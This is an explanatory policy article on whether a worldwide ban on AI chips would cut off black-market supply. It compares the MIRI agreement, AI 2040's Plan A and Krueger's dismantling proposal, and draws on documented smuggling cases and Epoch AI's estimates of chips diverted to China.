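# Would a universal AI chip ban cut off supply to black markets?

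## What would a universal AI chip ban forbid?

AI chips are processors built to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their sale to China, but smugglers still get many through. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, estimates that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024. Some advocates of a worldwide halt to AI development argue that smuggling persists because factories still make the chips and buyers in third countries can still get them lawfully, so a ban that ended both everywhere would cut off the black market's supply. Critics reply that millions of chips already exist, and insiders could divert them or governments could hide them.

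Whether a ban would cut off supply to black markets depends partly on what it forbids, and "ban" can mean very different rules. Of three recent proposals for worldwide control of AI chips, two would still let factories make the chips and companies buy them.

### Chips, fabs and export controls

Nvidia's H100, the usual reference point for AI chips, performs roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A single H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so developers link thousands of chips together in data centres. Analysts add up chips of different power by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing capacity of one H100.

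The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle plan to spend almost $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, most of it on AI infrastructure, and that American AI companies still cannot buy enough chips. Few fabs, the factories that make computer chips of all kinds, can make AI chips.

An export control is one country's rule on what its sellers may send abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules on AI chips. According to IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), BIS has trouble enforcing them, largely because of a small budget and outdated technology. Even with better funding, a national control would leave the chips legal to buy in most of the world, so a company in a permitted country could buy them openly and quietly ship them on.

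The United States can also relax the rule it wrote. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales to China of the H200, a stronger relative of the H100. The chips must first pass through an American testing laboratory so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s this way, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese fabs are expected to produce that year. It adds that the United States has little leverage once the chips are in China.

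Under a worldwide rule, buyers in third countries could no longer lawfully get AI chips without inspection. The rule could be a full ban, which would end production of the chips and make buying them illegal. It could also be a monitored regime, which would let people make, buy and use the chips only if authorities track each one and inspect the buildings that house them.

### Two proposals that keep the chips

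The most fully drafted text is for a ban of the monitored kind. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join over time. Members would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training of an already trained model above 10^23 FLOP. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, and smaller runs would need no approval. The 10^24 ceiling is low by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 ×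 10^24 FLOP to train.

For smuggling, the rules on who may hold chips matter more than those limits on their use. Within 120 days, members would have to find every cluster with a capacity above 16 H100e and house it in a facility declared to the coalition. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that threshold. Private owners would keep their property, and large data centres would stay where they are, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. Any transfer would need 14 days' notice and the coalition's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so owners could not explain missing chips simply by saying they had broken.

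Owners could keep chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside the declared facilities as long as nobody pooled or networked these sets into something larger. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because so few chips would take impractically long to complete a training run of the prohibited size. They considered requiring registration of all such chips but left it out because they don't expect many to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the big clusters. Members would make only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of these chips, so some legal trade would continue with little oversight.

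Production would continue too. Inspectors would track each new chip from the fab through sale and transport to its installation in a declared cluster. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says production facilities would either accept this monitoring or shut down. The coalition's council could also cap yearly output, so that members could replace ageing chips without stockpiling extra ones for a sudden attempt to build superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training thresholds and tracking rules but no cap, so the cap seems to have been an afterthought.

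Under the MIRI agreement, sales between members would have a presumption of approval, and sales to non-members a presumption of denial. For a country outside the coalition, the agreement is therefore an export control backed by more governments. If an important country stayed out, its smugglers would obtain chips in a lawful market and carry them across a border, much as smugglers do today, but that market would have many inspectors.

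Scher and colleagues mention a full ban on making new AI chips as a fallback if states could not monitor production and prevent smuggling. A ban would lower the risk of diversion, but the world would lose whatever useful work those chips would have done. Inspectors would still have to check that fabs had closed or were making only other kinds of chip. Scher and colleagues also concede that under their own plan, a country that broke the agreement could reach superintelligence quickly because the hardware would still exist. If the world decommissioned the chips and the supply chain instead, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their plan keeps the chips as a compromise between safety, political viability and the economic value of running existing models.

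The other monitored regime comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and put off superintelligence until 2040, while companies in several countries continue to build more capable models slowly and in the open. Plan A therefore requires a growing supply of chips, which the MIRI agreement only tolerates.

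Under the hardware policy that the blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, share knowledge of where all existing chips are, and keep all chips, old and new, in data centres that both can audit. In his follow-up essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander writes that fabs and buyers such as Google would have to register with the government and submit to inspection, and that buyers would need further permission to resell. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually carry software that lets either country's government halt them. Phones and laptops would need no licence. Alexander compares this to the American rules for Xanax and Adderall, under which factories and pharmacies register and keep records while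 the drugs stay on sale.

Each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified the results, so the scheme would have no world regulator. Membership would eventually extend to every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Rodriguez and Cox describe these arrangements in their write-up of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan.

*AI 2040* also sketches four alternatives to its main plan, Plan A. One of them, Plan S, is stricter and would try to delay superintelligence for decades. *AI 2040* treats it as a serious option, perhaps even a better one than Plan A. A common worry is that such a long pause will eventually break down and the race will resume at full speed. People who favor targeting the hardware reply that the race couldn't resume at full speed if governments had destroyed the fabs and the machines inside them, and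 the engineers had scattered to other work.

### A proposal to remove them

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, proposed roughly this kind of ban in April 2026. He wants governments to dismantle the compute supply chain, including both advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. He would prefer to do this through an international commitment, with ways for countries to check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in chips that inspectors had missed, perhaps well above the market price. Afterwards, they might monitor former industry workers in case some secretly start making chips again.

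Krueger proposes a full ban and would also take away the chips already in data centres. A full ban alone ends production and lawful purchase, but could in principle leave existing data centres running until their chips wear out.

He is less exact about what the ban would cover. Advanced fabs also make the processors in phones and laptops, and he speaks of closing "much of" the leading hardware companies' operations without saying which parts would stay open. He thinks that, apart from losing AI itself, consumers would hardly notice the loss of a decade's progress in AI hardware. He expects any such effort to miss some chips and to become less effective the longer governments wait.

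| | New production | Lawful buyers | Existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Continues | Most of the world; restricted countries only on US terms | Stay with their owners |
| MIRI agreement | Continues under inspection, with a possible yearly cap | Members, with each sale tracked; outsiders face a presumption of denial | Clusters above 16 H100e go into declared facilities; smaller lots may stay outside |
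| Plan A | Continues under joint US-China control | Registered, inspected companies; resale by permission | Located, then held in audited data centres |
| Krueger's proposal | Ends; governments dismantle the fabs | None | Governments buy them up and remove them |

### Where black-market chips would come from

A black market in AI chips is any trade in them that breaks the rules in force. Under every one of these regimes, the chips that enter it in a given year satisfy the same sum:

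**yearly black-market supply = diverted new sales + chips leaking from the existing stock + secret production**

This is true by definition, because every illicit chip either came from a lawful fab in the current year, already existed before the current year, or came from an undeclared fab. We count each chip once, when it leaves lawful hands or, if it was made in secret, when it first goes on sale, so sales between smugglers don't add to the total.

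The starvation argument is about new chips diverted from lawful sales. The number diverted each year equals the number sold to lawful buyers multiplied by the share that is diverted. Under a full ban there are no lawful sales, so there are no new chips to divert, however corrupt customs officers are. This is why the argument is strongest for a full ban. A monitored regime has to keep the diverted share tiny every year, while lawful sales stay large and, under Plan A, grow.

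Leakage from the existing stock is also a share of a total. *AI 2040* supposes that the world will have around 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If one part in a thousand leaked in a year, that would be 200,000 H100e, more than the 140,000 chips in the smuggling estimate for 2024, even allowing for differences between the units. Stopping production would not reduce this figure at first, but nobody would replace the chips that fail, so thieves would have fewer to draw from over time. Krueger's version would shrink the pool at once, by however many chips governments managed to collect. However, buyers who can no longer get new chips will pay more for old ones, and higher prices will tempt more custodians to sell.

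It is harder to say whether a full ban or a monitored regime would lead to more secret production. A full ban makes an illicit fab more profitable, since it would have no lawful competitors. But a monitored regime keeps the equipment and skilled staff in place, and an undeclared batch is probably easier to hide in a busy licensed fab than in one that is supposed to be shut down.

The sum covers only trade, so it leaves out one important way a ban could fail. A government could keep its own chips off the register and use them to run a secret AI programme, even if black-market supply were zero. Whoever holds chips smuggled before the ban could also keep using them until they broke down or an inspector found them.

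## How do restricted AI chips reach buyers today?

The United States began restricting AI chips as a class in October 2022. Its earlier controls covered chipmaking equipment and sales to particular companies, such as the Chinese electronics firm Huawei. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened the limits and widened their scope, which gave smugglers more to gain. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the smuggling trade was still fairly small at that point.

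Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export rules. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began to require a licence for that chip too. The Financial Times estimated that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China over the next three months. The US lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

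Much the same has happened since the United States reopened sales of the stronger H200. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting, the Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but most were never shipped. Beijing had again restricted imports and urged its companies to buy Chinese chips. Those companies have also ordered around two million of a newer Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, which US rules allow, but one data-centre executive says Nvidia has told them it probably won't ship the chip. US rules therefore let Chinese developers buy far more chips than they can get, and smugglers have plenty of customers.

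### The usual route

American controls do not verify where a chip ends up, as Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues point out in *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio. Most smuggled chips seem to be sold first through ordinary sales. A company in a country where no licence is needed orders and receives servers, and intermediaries then send some or all of them on to China. Malaysia and Singapore are mentioned most often. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*, prosecutors also allege an attempt to send chips through Thailand.

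CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes two ways to smuggle AI chips. Shell companies can buy fairly small lots from resellers in various countries and re-export them. Smugglers can also set up a real cloud provider in a third country, buy large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and re-export some of what they buy. Sellers probably find it harder to refuse a cloud provider, because a working data centre has a plausible reason to buy thousands of chips.

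The trade is fairly open inside China because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that the United States has restricted. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to stock the chips. One vendor told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. CNAS's analysts searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the analysts call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

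Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. A broker who calls himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip, for a Chinese electrical appliance maker. Other buyers include institutions that the United States has tried hardest to keep out, such as the universities described in Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026). CNAS estimates that the smugglers in three reported cases made about $140 million, more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year.

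Smuggling estimates don't cover every way that Chinese companies get AI computing power. CNAS notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that runs the world's leading fabs, was investigated for its part in making chips for Huawei, and it counts those chips separately from smuggled ones. The estimates also exclude computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad, which American rules generally permit.

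### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates how many chips are smuggled into China by counting diversions from the lawful supply chain and, separately, resales to buyers in China. The two counts should roughly agree because every smuggled chip goes through both steps. Each count uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which the analysts give each unknown a range of plausible values, draw a value from each range at random, compute the total, and repeat this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the estimate is.

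The diversion count starts from cases that prosecutors or journalists alleged in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. The analysts reduce that figure, since some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then increase it to allow for cases that nobody has uncovered:

**total smuggled = alleged volume × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate**

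The result is a median of about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that spread comes from the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that investigators or reporters have found. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. The medians imply that roughly 130,000 H100e of the alleged volume remain after the discounts. The true total would be about 160,000 if investigators had found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 1.3 million if they had found 10 percent. This eightfold spread from the detection rate alone is nearly as wide as the ninefold spread in the published interval.

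Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI drew on figures for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. That seems reasonable, but it is an analogy, and choosing a different one would change the total by hundreds of thousands of chips.

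The resale count is the number of dealers in China multiplied by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, it widens the range to 20 to 200 dealers because journalists reported less on how many there were. It also allows for much larger dealers during the H20 restriction, when Gate of the Era reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips. It then adds roughly a fifth for companies that arrange their own imports instead of buying from dealers. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

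Epoch AI averages the two counts, giving more weight to the diversion count, for which some indictments state specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is close to the higher of the two medians because both distributions have a long tail of very large totals, and averaging draws from them raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, probably by more than the evidence justifies, since five of the cases appear in both datasets.

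If the median estimate is right, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's. That is about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time. At the top of the estimated range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's capacity.

### Do the other estimates agree?

CNAS's median for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, the same number that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund uses. Its 90 percent interval is even wider than Epoch AI's, from about 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, projected the CNAS figure forward and arrived at 452,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI sets its own medians beside these:

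| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| H100e, total through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more in how powerful they assume the chips were than in how many there were. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that about 83 percent of the chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent and more of the older A100s. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of B200s and B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, than ChinaTalk did.

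The agreement among CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI provides less support for their estimates than it would if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS, so all three depend on the same few newspaper investigations from 2024. The diversion count is the main newer evidence, and it depends heavily on two cases.

### Two cases make up most of the documented volume

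Epoch AI lists twelve cases on the diversion side:

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
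| Three small cases | 466 | about 150 |
| **Total** | **about 157,000** | **about 282,000** |

Two companies account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e in Epoch AI's estimate, or 89 percent. One is Supermicro, an American server maker. Prosecutors accuse its staff of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. The other is Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. If the claims about both companies were wrong, only about 30,000 H100e would remain. Epoch AI accounts for some of this uncertainty by using a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the Supermicro servers that reached China.

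The smaller cases rest on mixed evidence. Li Ming and Aperia total $390 million, which matches the value of the servers in a Singaporean prosecution that CNAS describes. The Hao Global figure comes from a plea deal. Hao Global is probably the Houston firm that pleaded guilty to smuggling along with its owner, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. William and Mike are names that brokers gave reporters.

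By mid-November 2026, the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. Most defendants have not pleaded guilty, and most of the volume in the table has not been proven in court.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI therefore models the number that reached China as anywhere from zero to 50,000.

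The Commerce Department opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). In February 2025, police and customs officers in Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies over suspected false declarations. The servers involved had gone through Singapore to Malaysia, and the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and the next month Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department later took over the American inquiry as a criminal investigation.

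Singapore's inquiry was inconclusive. In February 2026, the police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed any offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role in the company. They issued a warning and barred her from returning to the country. Singapore had asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

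Megaspeed says that it takes export controls "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to fully inventory its chips.

On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment that connects Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They accuse a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, of coordinating shipments of Nvidia servers to China and using his own companies to conceal that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China (Justice Department, *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). His two co-defendants are former Supermicro officials.

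Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) reports that Supermicro placed a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025. Prosecutors allege that one of the officials then asked a broker to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. At eight chips per server, that would be about 8,000 chips. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls. The official has pleaded not guilty, and Shao and the other defendant are fugitives.

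The new charges make it more likely that chips reached China on Megaspeed's behalf, but they do not account for the 50,000 missing chips. Prosecutors have charged three people but not the company, and have not accused its former chief executive of wrongdoing. A week before the indictment, Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and promised to find out whether it had.

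Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the pass-through company in the original Supermicro indictment as separate firms, and noted that Megaspeed's reported suppliers were Nvidia and another server maker, Aivres. If prosecutors are right, some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed, so Epoch AI's two largest entries are less independent than they seemed in April. This does not necessarily mean that the total counts those servers twice, since servers ordered by a front company would probably not appear among Megaspeed's own imports.

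### New cases and a new route in autumn 2026

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a server business in California. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), prosecutors accuse him of smuggling servers from 2023 to 2024 using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. Singh's *US alleges California man smuggled export-controlled servers to China* (2026) reports that the servers went to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which required no licence, and then on to China.

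Two shipping companies in Malaysia paid EarthMade more than $176 million between January and October 2024, according to the indictment described in Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). In one alleged transaction, Lui paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers and had them sent from California to Malaysia. One of his alleged partners later told an official there that the servers had gone on to a buyer in China. At that price per server, the alleged $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each held eight. The actual number is uncertain because the shipments allegedly mixed AI chips with gaming cards.

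EarthMade does not appear in Epoch AI's April 2026 list. If the charges are true, Lui moved about as many chips as one of the list's Singaporean entries involved, and the public did not learn of it until about two years after the scheme ended. Other cases have taken longer. In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people over alleged exports through Singapore and Malaysia that began in October 2022, the month the first controls appeared. These delays are one reason to doubt the top of Epoch AI's range for the detection rate.

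Smugglers have also begun to buy chips in Europe, according to anonymous traders who spoke to the Financial Times. The traders said that sellers started redirecting shipments in late 2025, as the United States put pressure on the Southeast Asian routes, and have redirected more in recent months. The sellers buy chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and send them through Hong Kong to mainland China. European authorities have not confirmed these accounts. Germany's customs directorate and Danish authorities said only that they monitor the trade.

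By these accounts, the European route is a poor substitute for the Southeast Asian one, which could carry large training servers. The European route mostly carries individual chips that buyers have to build into working systems after they arrive. Traders say it also has less capacity and is less reliable. Price increases in China fit these accounts. Some high-end chips have doubled in price over six months, and the RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card that the United States bars from export to China, rose from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan in five months. Lawful purchases have also fallen short, so smugglers' troubles do not explain all of the increase. Still, pressure on one region appears to have reduced the supply for a while and sent buyers to another region where the same chips were lawfully on sale.

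### How much of the documented volume began as a lawful sale?

Epoch AI does not calculate this share, but its list of cases allows a rough estimate. The Supermicro entry consists of servers that the manufacturer sold to a company outside China. The Megaspeed entry consists of hardware that Megaspeed bought through the ordinary supply chain and imported. Together, these two entries make up 89 percent of the documented volume. Adding Li Ming and Aperia brings the share to about 95 percent, if those entries are the Singaporean server purchases. Most of the remainder comes from brokers in China, whose chips have no clear history. Even if Megaspeed smuggled nothing, the share among the remaining cases would be above 90 percent.

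Some of these sales only appeared lawful. If prosecutors are right about Supermicro, people inside the company knew where the servers were going, so those sales were illegal from the start. But the chips came from a lawful fab, and a manufacturer could sell them openly because the declared buyer was in a country where such purchases were legal.

The documented cases may not be typical of the trade. A $100 million server order leaves invoices, bank transfers and shipping records, while a dealer who sells a few dozen used cards leaves few records. The documented volume is also less than half of Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole trade, so second-hand chips could make up a larger share of the rest.

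The models on sale in China suggest that most chips sold there are also new. The Financial Times reported that in mid-2025 the B200, then among Nvidia's newest chips, was widely available on the Chinese black market and the most sought-after model there. Epoch AI estimates that Blackwell chips, such as the B200, made up roughly half of those smuggled that year. Blackwell chips were too new for many of them to have come from old stock.

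## Would smuggling stop if nobody could buy AI chips lawfully?

More than 90 percent of documented smuggling, by volume, began with a sale that looked lawful. Advocates of a full ban argue that smugglers depend on such sales at every stage, so a ban would do far more than make smuggling riskier.

### What smugglers gain from a lawful market

A smuggler's order looks like any other large order. William's order for 2,400 H100s was big enough to trigger a mandatory site visit from Nvidia, but according to a report quoted by Epoch AI, Nvidia's staff wanted to make sure the costly equipment was properly installed. Even an implausible buyer can serve as cover. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the company placing the orders could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying.

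Countries along the smuggling route have little reason to look closely at chip shipments, because the export restrictions are mainly American. Singapore's police, for example, investigated Megaspeed over suspected false declarations, not over breaches of those restrictions.

Smugglers hardly need to hide servers from Chinese customs. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. If that is right, smugglers concealed the servers when leaving Malaysia but declared them on arrival in China.

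Today, a customs officer who finds a crate of AI chips has to work out where it is going and who will use it. Under a full ban that China also enforced, the officer would mostly just have to recognise the chips. Dealers in China, who handle 82 percent of smuggled chips by Epoch AI's median estimate, could no longer advertise. Buyers and sellers would have to find each other in private, and either might be an undercover officer. Scher and colleagues suggest sting operations of this kind for unmonitored chips.

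However, if a full ban left existing data centres running, their operators would still lawfully send chips for repair, move them between sites and eventually ship them for destruction. A smuggler with the right paperwork could disguise illegal shipments as lawful ones.

The ban would also have to define an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Smugglers already deal in powerful gaming cards such as the RTX 5090. If governments allowed those cards to stay on sale, smugglers could still place orders for them that looked legitimate.

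### Which routes need a lawful buyer?

| Route | Needs lawful sales of new chips? | Under a full ban | Under a monitored regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | Yes | Ends; smugglers have to bribe people who already hold chips | Survives only if a shell company can pass registration and inspection |
| Cloud firms that over-order | Yes | Ends for new chips; firms could still sell what they have | Survives, mostly in amounts small enough for audits to miss |
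| Small resellers | Mostly | Shrinks to trade in old chips | Survives best where small lots go unregistered |
| Second-hand sales | No | Continues illegally while the stock lasts | Continues, but tracked chips are harder to sell |

A shell company helps smugglers only if someone will sell to a firm they barely know, and fines have not made sellers careful enough to close this route. Fortune (2026) reports that chips still reach China through front companies, even though BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over twelve months for smuggling semiconductor technology there. Of that sum, $252 million came from one case, in which Applied Materials shipped chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary.

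If nobody sold new chips, a smuggler would have to bribe someone who already had some. The smuggler might still use a shell company that posed as a repair or recycling business. To prevent this, the MIRI agreement prohibits salvaging or reselling parts from broken AI hardware without express permission.

Under a universal ban, cloud firms could no longer order 10,000 chips and divert half of them to the black market. They would still own the chips they had bought before the ban, probably in large numbers, and could sell some and falsify their inventories. The problem would then be theft or fraud by a custodian, and the number of chips at risk would be fixed.

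Some small resellers claim large stocks. In the marketplace listings that CNAS (2025) found, sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. Under a full ban, these dealers could sell only chips that already existed.

Smugglers would do better under the MIRI agreement, because people could keep up to the equivalent of 16 H100s outside the declared facilities. A dealer who wanted 400 H100s could buy them from 25 people with a full allowance each. Satellites and electricity records would not reveal purchases of this size. Scher and colleagues rate stings, black-market monitoring, compulsory reporting and paying owners to hand over their chips as the most useful domestic tools for groups of roughly 16 to 100 chips. They consider sales records less reliable at that scale.

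Second-hand sales are the only route that doesn't need a lawful buyer, because the seller already has the chip. A ban would only make the sale illegal. Judging by the documented cases, second-hand sales are a minor source today, but they would become the main one under a full ban.

### How much over-ordering would survive inspection?

A monitored regime would still have lawful buyers, so a cloud firm could order more chips than it needed, but it would have much more trouble explaining where they went. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on buyers, checks on each chip's location after the sale, and caps on production. The caps would also limit the number of new chips that could be diverted.

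*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds a chain of custody, a record of who is responsible for each chip at any time. If a chip goes missing, the last recorded holder is responsible, which gives every company a reason to check its customers. Belfield thinks random audits would be enough, because a data centre for the largest training runs needs so many chips that inspectors wouldn't have to check every one.

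A simple calculation supports him for large diversions. Suppose inspectors pick *n* chips at random from the sales register and ask to see each one. If the firm has diverted a share *f* of its chips, the chance that at least one of the chosen chips is missing is approximately:

**1 − (1 − f)^n**

About 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, or 37 percent, are unaccounted for. With that many missing, inspectors who checked ten chips at random from the firm's records would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If a firm had diverted only 1 percent of its chips, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance.

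If a company had diverted one in every thousand of its chips, such as 100 out of 100,000, an audit that checked 300 chips would have only a 26 percent chance of finding one missing. Five such audits over five years would raise the chance to 78 percent, provided the company could not forge serial numbers or borrow chips for the inspections.

Audits of this kind would probably end diversion on the scale that prosecutors allege against Supermicro's staff. They would be much less effective against many firms that each lost a few chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* makes the related point that each new deployment by American companies expanding abroad creates another opportunity for diversion. Under Plan A the number of chips grows every year, and the number of places to divert them from probably grows too.

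Inspectors also need an accurate register of chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification under Plan A can't be "trustless" as hoped, because each side has to trust the other's initial declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. This problem is serious for old chips but less so for new ones, since inspectors could register each one at the fab, before any buyer could conceal it.

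### What if some countries stayed out?

The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition would not need universal membership if it controlled the chips, the fabs and access to cloud computing. Members would refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment for making them. They would also check how their own data centres were used, to stop non-members from renting chips they couldn't buy. Chips that non-members already had would gradually break down or become obsolete.

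Because the supply chain is narrow, the team thinks that no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. Other countries would have reasons to join, including access to the coalition's computers for approved uses. Those that refused would face trade restrictions, such as bans on importing their AI services. The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further and would let only members own potentially dangerous AI chips.

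Smugglers couldn't use a non-member country the way they use Malaysia, where companies can receive thousands of new servers without arousing suspicion. A company in a non-member country would face a presumption of denial, so it couldn't place the innocent-looking orders that this route depends on. A non-member could more easily take over China's present role as a place where dealers openly sell smuggled chips, but those chips would still have to come from elsewhere, most likely from insiders in member countries.

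This reasoning fails if the country outside the coalition has its own fabs or large data centres, because it could then supply smugglers as well as buy from them. The team accepts that countries with very large numbers of chips have to join, and expects most to give in because they depend on trade with the United States or China. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large clusters, but the coalition might have to use force if it refused.

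The team also lists many of the objections to its own argument:

- Members would have to watch every country outside, and small countries might stay out to avoid sharing the cost.
- A member could secretly move a forbidden project to a non-member.
- Researchers could emigrate, and companies outside could undercut those that obeyed the rules.
- Non-members could develop better chips, or algorithms that need fewer of them.

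Better algorithms would most weaken the argument that a ban would cut off black markets, because a few smuggled chips would then be more useful. But the team thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage.

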